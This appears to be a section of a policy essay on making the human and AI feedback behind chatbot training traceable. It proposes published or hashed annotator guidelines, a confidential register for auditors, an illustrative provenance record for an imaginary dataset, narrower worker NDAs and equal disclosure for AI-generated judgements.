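Publishing guidelines would do more to explain a model's values than publishing a vendor list, but it is also riskier. People could write spam that meets the criteria, or look for dangerous requests that the rules don't cover. Workers could learn to give the expected answer without reading the question.

Some companies have published their guidelines, however. Since 2015, Google has published the full handbook for the people who rate its search results. It is more than 160 pages long, and website owners study it for ways to raise their rankings, yet Google continues to update and publish it. In early 2023, OpenAI published the part of its reviewers' guidelines on political and controversial topics, which told reviewers not to favour any political group. Both companies chose what to release, so these cases do not show that every guideline is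 safe to publish. But they make it hard to argue that rules about political balance have to stay secret because someone might exploit them.

The risk is much greater for worked examples about weapons, fraud or self-harm than for political ones, so a developer could publish the political examples and show the dangerous ones only to auditors. It would have to disclose the examples in some form, because xAI's general principles revealed very little about what the company wanted from its tutors.

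A developer that won't publish its current guidelines could still publish a cryptographic hash of each version on the day it takes effect. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and changing even one comma in the file changes the string. If the developer later releases the guidelines, anyone can recompute the hash and check whether the file is the same. A matching hash wouldn't prove that workers ever received that file, so an auditor would still have to ask some of them.

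### A register for regulators and accredited auditors

Many objections to publication don't apply to a confidential register. The developer and each vendor would register every dataset when they finished it, and regulators and accredited auditors could look up the entry. Competitors and the public would see only selected fields.

A central register would attract thieves, and the data breach at Mercor shows that the risk is real. The register therefore shouldn't store passports or millions of judgements. It could hold an index of which company has which record, for how long, and the hash of each file. The records would stay with the companies, and an auditor with a good reason could ask for them. Someone who broke into the register would learn who worked with whom, which might be embarrassing but wouldn't expose any worker.

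Leaving records with the companies makes it easier for them to submit false ones. Inspections have to be frequent enough, and fines large enough, that cheating loses money on average. Suppose a vendor saves $1m by reporting wages it didn't pay, and the regulator inspects 5% of entries each year. If an inspection always uncovers the fraud, the fine must exceed $20m ($1m divided by 0.05). If inspectors miss half of the frauds, it must exceed $40m. Without enforcement, a register would go unchecked. Shen and colleagues recommend that any disclosure law put one agency in charge, give it enough resources and set penalties in proportion to the violation.

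Small companies would find registration harder than Google would. The law could exempt datasets below a certain size, but developers could split a large order into small ones. A better rule would base the duty to register on the size of the developer that uses the data, and make that developer pay for its vendors' records. A ten-person outsourcing firm would then have to keep only its payroll and guideline versions, which it needs anyway, and wouldn't have to hire anyone to write reports.

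### A sample provenance record

The record below describes the imaginary dataset of 60,000 comparisons from Kenya, the Philippines and Spain. "Auditor-only" fields are open to regulators and accredited auditors under a duty of confidence. "Withheld" means the company keeps the information and normally shows it to nobody outside.

| Field | Sample entry | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, size and dates | "Preferences 3", 60,000 comparisons, January to March 2026 | Public | California already requires approximate size and dates |
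| Models trained on it | Chatbot version 4, from April 2026 | Public | Otherwise nobody knows which product the record concerns |
| Companies involved | The vendor; outsourcing firms in Nairobi and Manila; the vendor's platform in Spain | Public at launch | Workers and inspectors can identify the employer |
| Price paid to the vendor | $4 per comparison | Auditor-only | Rival vendors could undercut it |
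| Why these workers | "To learn what ordinary users in three markets prefer" | Public | Readers can judge whether the workforce suits the purpose |
| Workforce | 600 people; 20,000 judgements per country; the ten busiest people made 4% of them | Public | Shows whether a few people dominated, without naming them |
| Combined backgrounds | Country by profession by politics | Auditor-only | Small groups could identify people |
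| Hourly pay | Kenya $3–5, Philippines $4–6, Spain $14–18, with waiting time counted as work | Public | Workers can report a false figure |
| Payslips and time logs | One file per worker | Auditor-only | Needed to check the pay range, but private |
| General rules and political examples | Seven dated versions, with the company that wrote each part | Public at launch | They affect contested answers, and users have an interest in them |
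| Examples about weapons, fraud and self-harm | 140 examples | Auditor-only | They could help attackers |
| Rules for discarding judgements | "We dropped 2,900 that took under 20 seconds" | Public | Discarding can change which answer wins |
| Raw judgements | 62,900 rows with worker codes and guideline versions | Auditor-only | A competitor could train on them |
| AI models used | Two named models wrote the answers; none judged them | Public | Readers can trace the models' own training |
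| Hidden checks on workers | 300 questions with known answers | Withheld while in use | A leak would let careless workers pass |
| Names and identity documents | Held by the firm that hired each worker | Withheld, except for a sample that an auditor draws | Protects workers while allowing checks |
| Latest audit | "June 2026: auditor interviewed 60 workers" | Public | Distinguishes a checked record from an unchecked one |

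*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* notes that technical reports often explain only partly, or not at all, why developers chose particular workers. Stating the reasons would take little effort, and it would help an auditor decide whether to focus more on the workers' backgrounds or their instructions.

Much of the public part already has a precedent. Zhang and colleagues documented a preference dataset they bought through a commercial labelling platform, which they didn't name in that account. They reported 3,603 annotators in five countries, pay of $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education, and a median of 67 comparisons per person. They also said annotators were instructed to follow their own opinions rather than an external rubric. The dataset was for research and the pay was good, so publishing these details was easier for them than it would be for a company that pays $3 an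 hour. Still, their account shows that a buyer can get this information from a vendor.

A developer would probably object most to publishing its political examples. It could say that they took expert effort to write and that journalists would quote the worst one out of context. Both are true, but users can already see the resulting answers, and a public example would let them tell a deliberate policy from a mistake. If an example contained a valuable method, the developer could give the regulator a reason and ask to have it moved to the auditor-only part.

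### NDAs limited to real secrets

Many of these records depend on workers being able to say that an entry is wrong. One way to give workers the freedom that Communications Workers of America asks for is to replace phrases like "anything related to the company's operations" with a list of what is actually secret. The list would cover trade secrets, such as unreleased test questions and current rubrics, and personal data about users, victims and colleagues. Workers would be free to discuss everything else.

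An NDA limited to these categories would free workers to talk about pay, hours, training and unpaid waiting. It would help less with an inquiry into a model's values, because current guidelines probably count as trade secrets. The agreement would therefore need an exception for accredited auditors, as well as for doctors, lawyers, unions and public authorities. Secrecy about guidelines could end when the developer publishes them or after a fixed period, perhaps two years.

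Workers can't always tell what a trade secret is, so the contract should specify more than "trade secrets." The vendor knows which files are sensitive, so it should label them and give each worker a list. If it forgets to label a document, it should bear the risk. A narrower agreement still wouldn't protect contractors who stop getting work after they speak, so they would also need a confidential way to correct the register.

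### If AI models do the judging

Requiring developers to disclose human work might encourage them to use less of it. A developer could have a model rank the answers and report truthfully that no data workers took part. Fewer people would then have jobs, and the public would know no more about who shaped the model.

Part of the reply is to require the same record for AI feedback, so that developers would save little paperwork by switching to it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting the exact model and version, the prompts, the decision rules and how the results were checked. McMillan-Major and Bender want creators who use automatic annotations to describe, as far as possible, the people behind the annotating system's training data.

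Another reason to trace models is that they can pass their faults on to later models. Hong and colleagues found in Anthropic's technical report that an early version of Claude 4 had accidentally been trained on false statements generated by Claude 3, and then repeated them. An auditor could use one of their model maps to trace a new chatbot to the older model that judged its answers, and then to that model's own preference data. The trail would end early if the older model's developer had kept no record of its workers.

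For models that already exist, that information may be gone. A register could still cover the people who now write the principles and rubrics that AI judges apply. There are fewer of them than there were annotators, so documenting their work should cost less, and each may have more influence.
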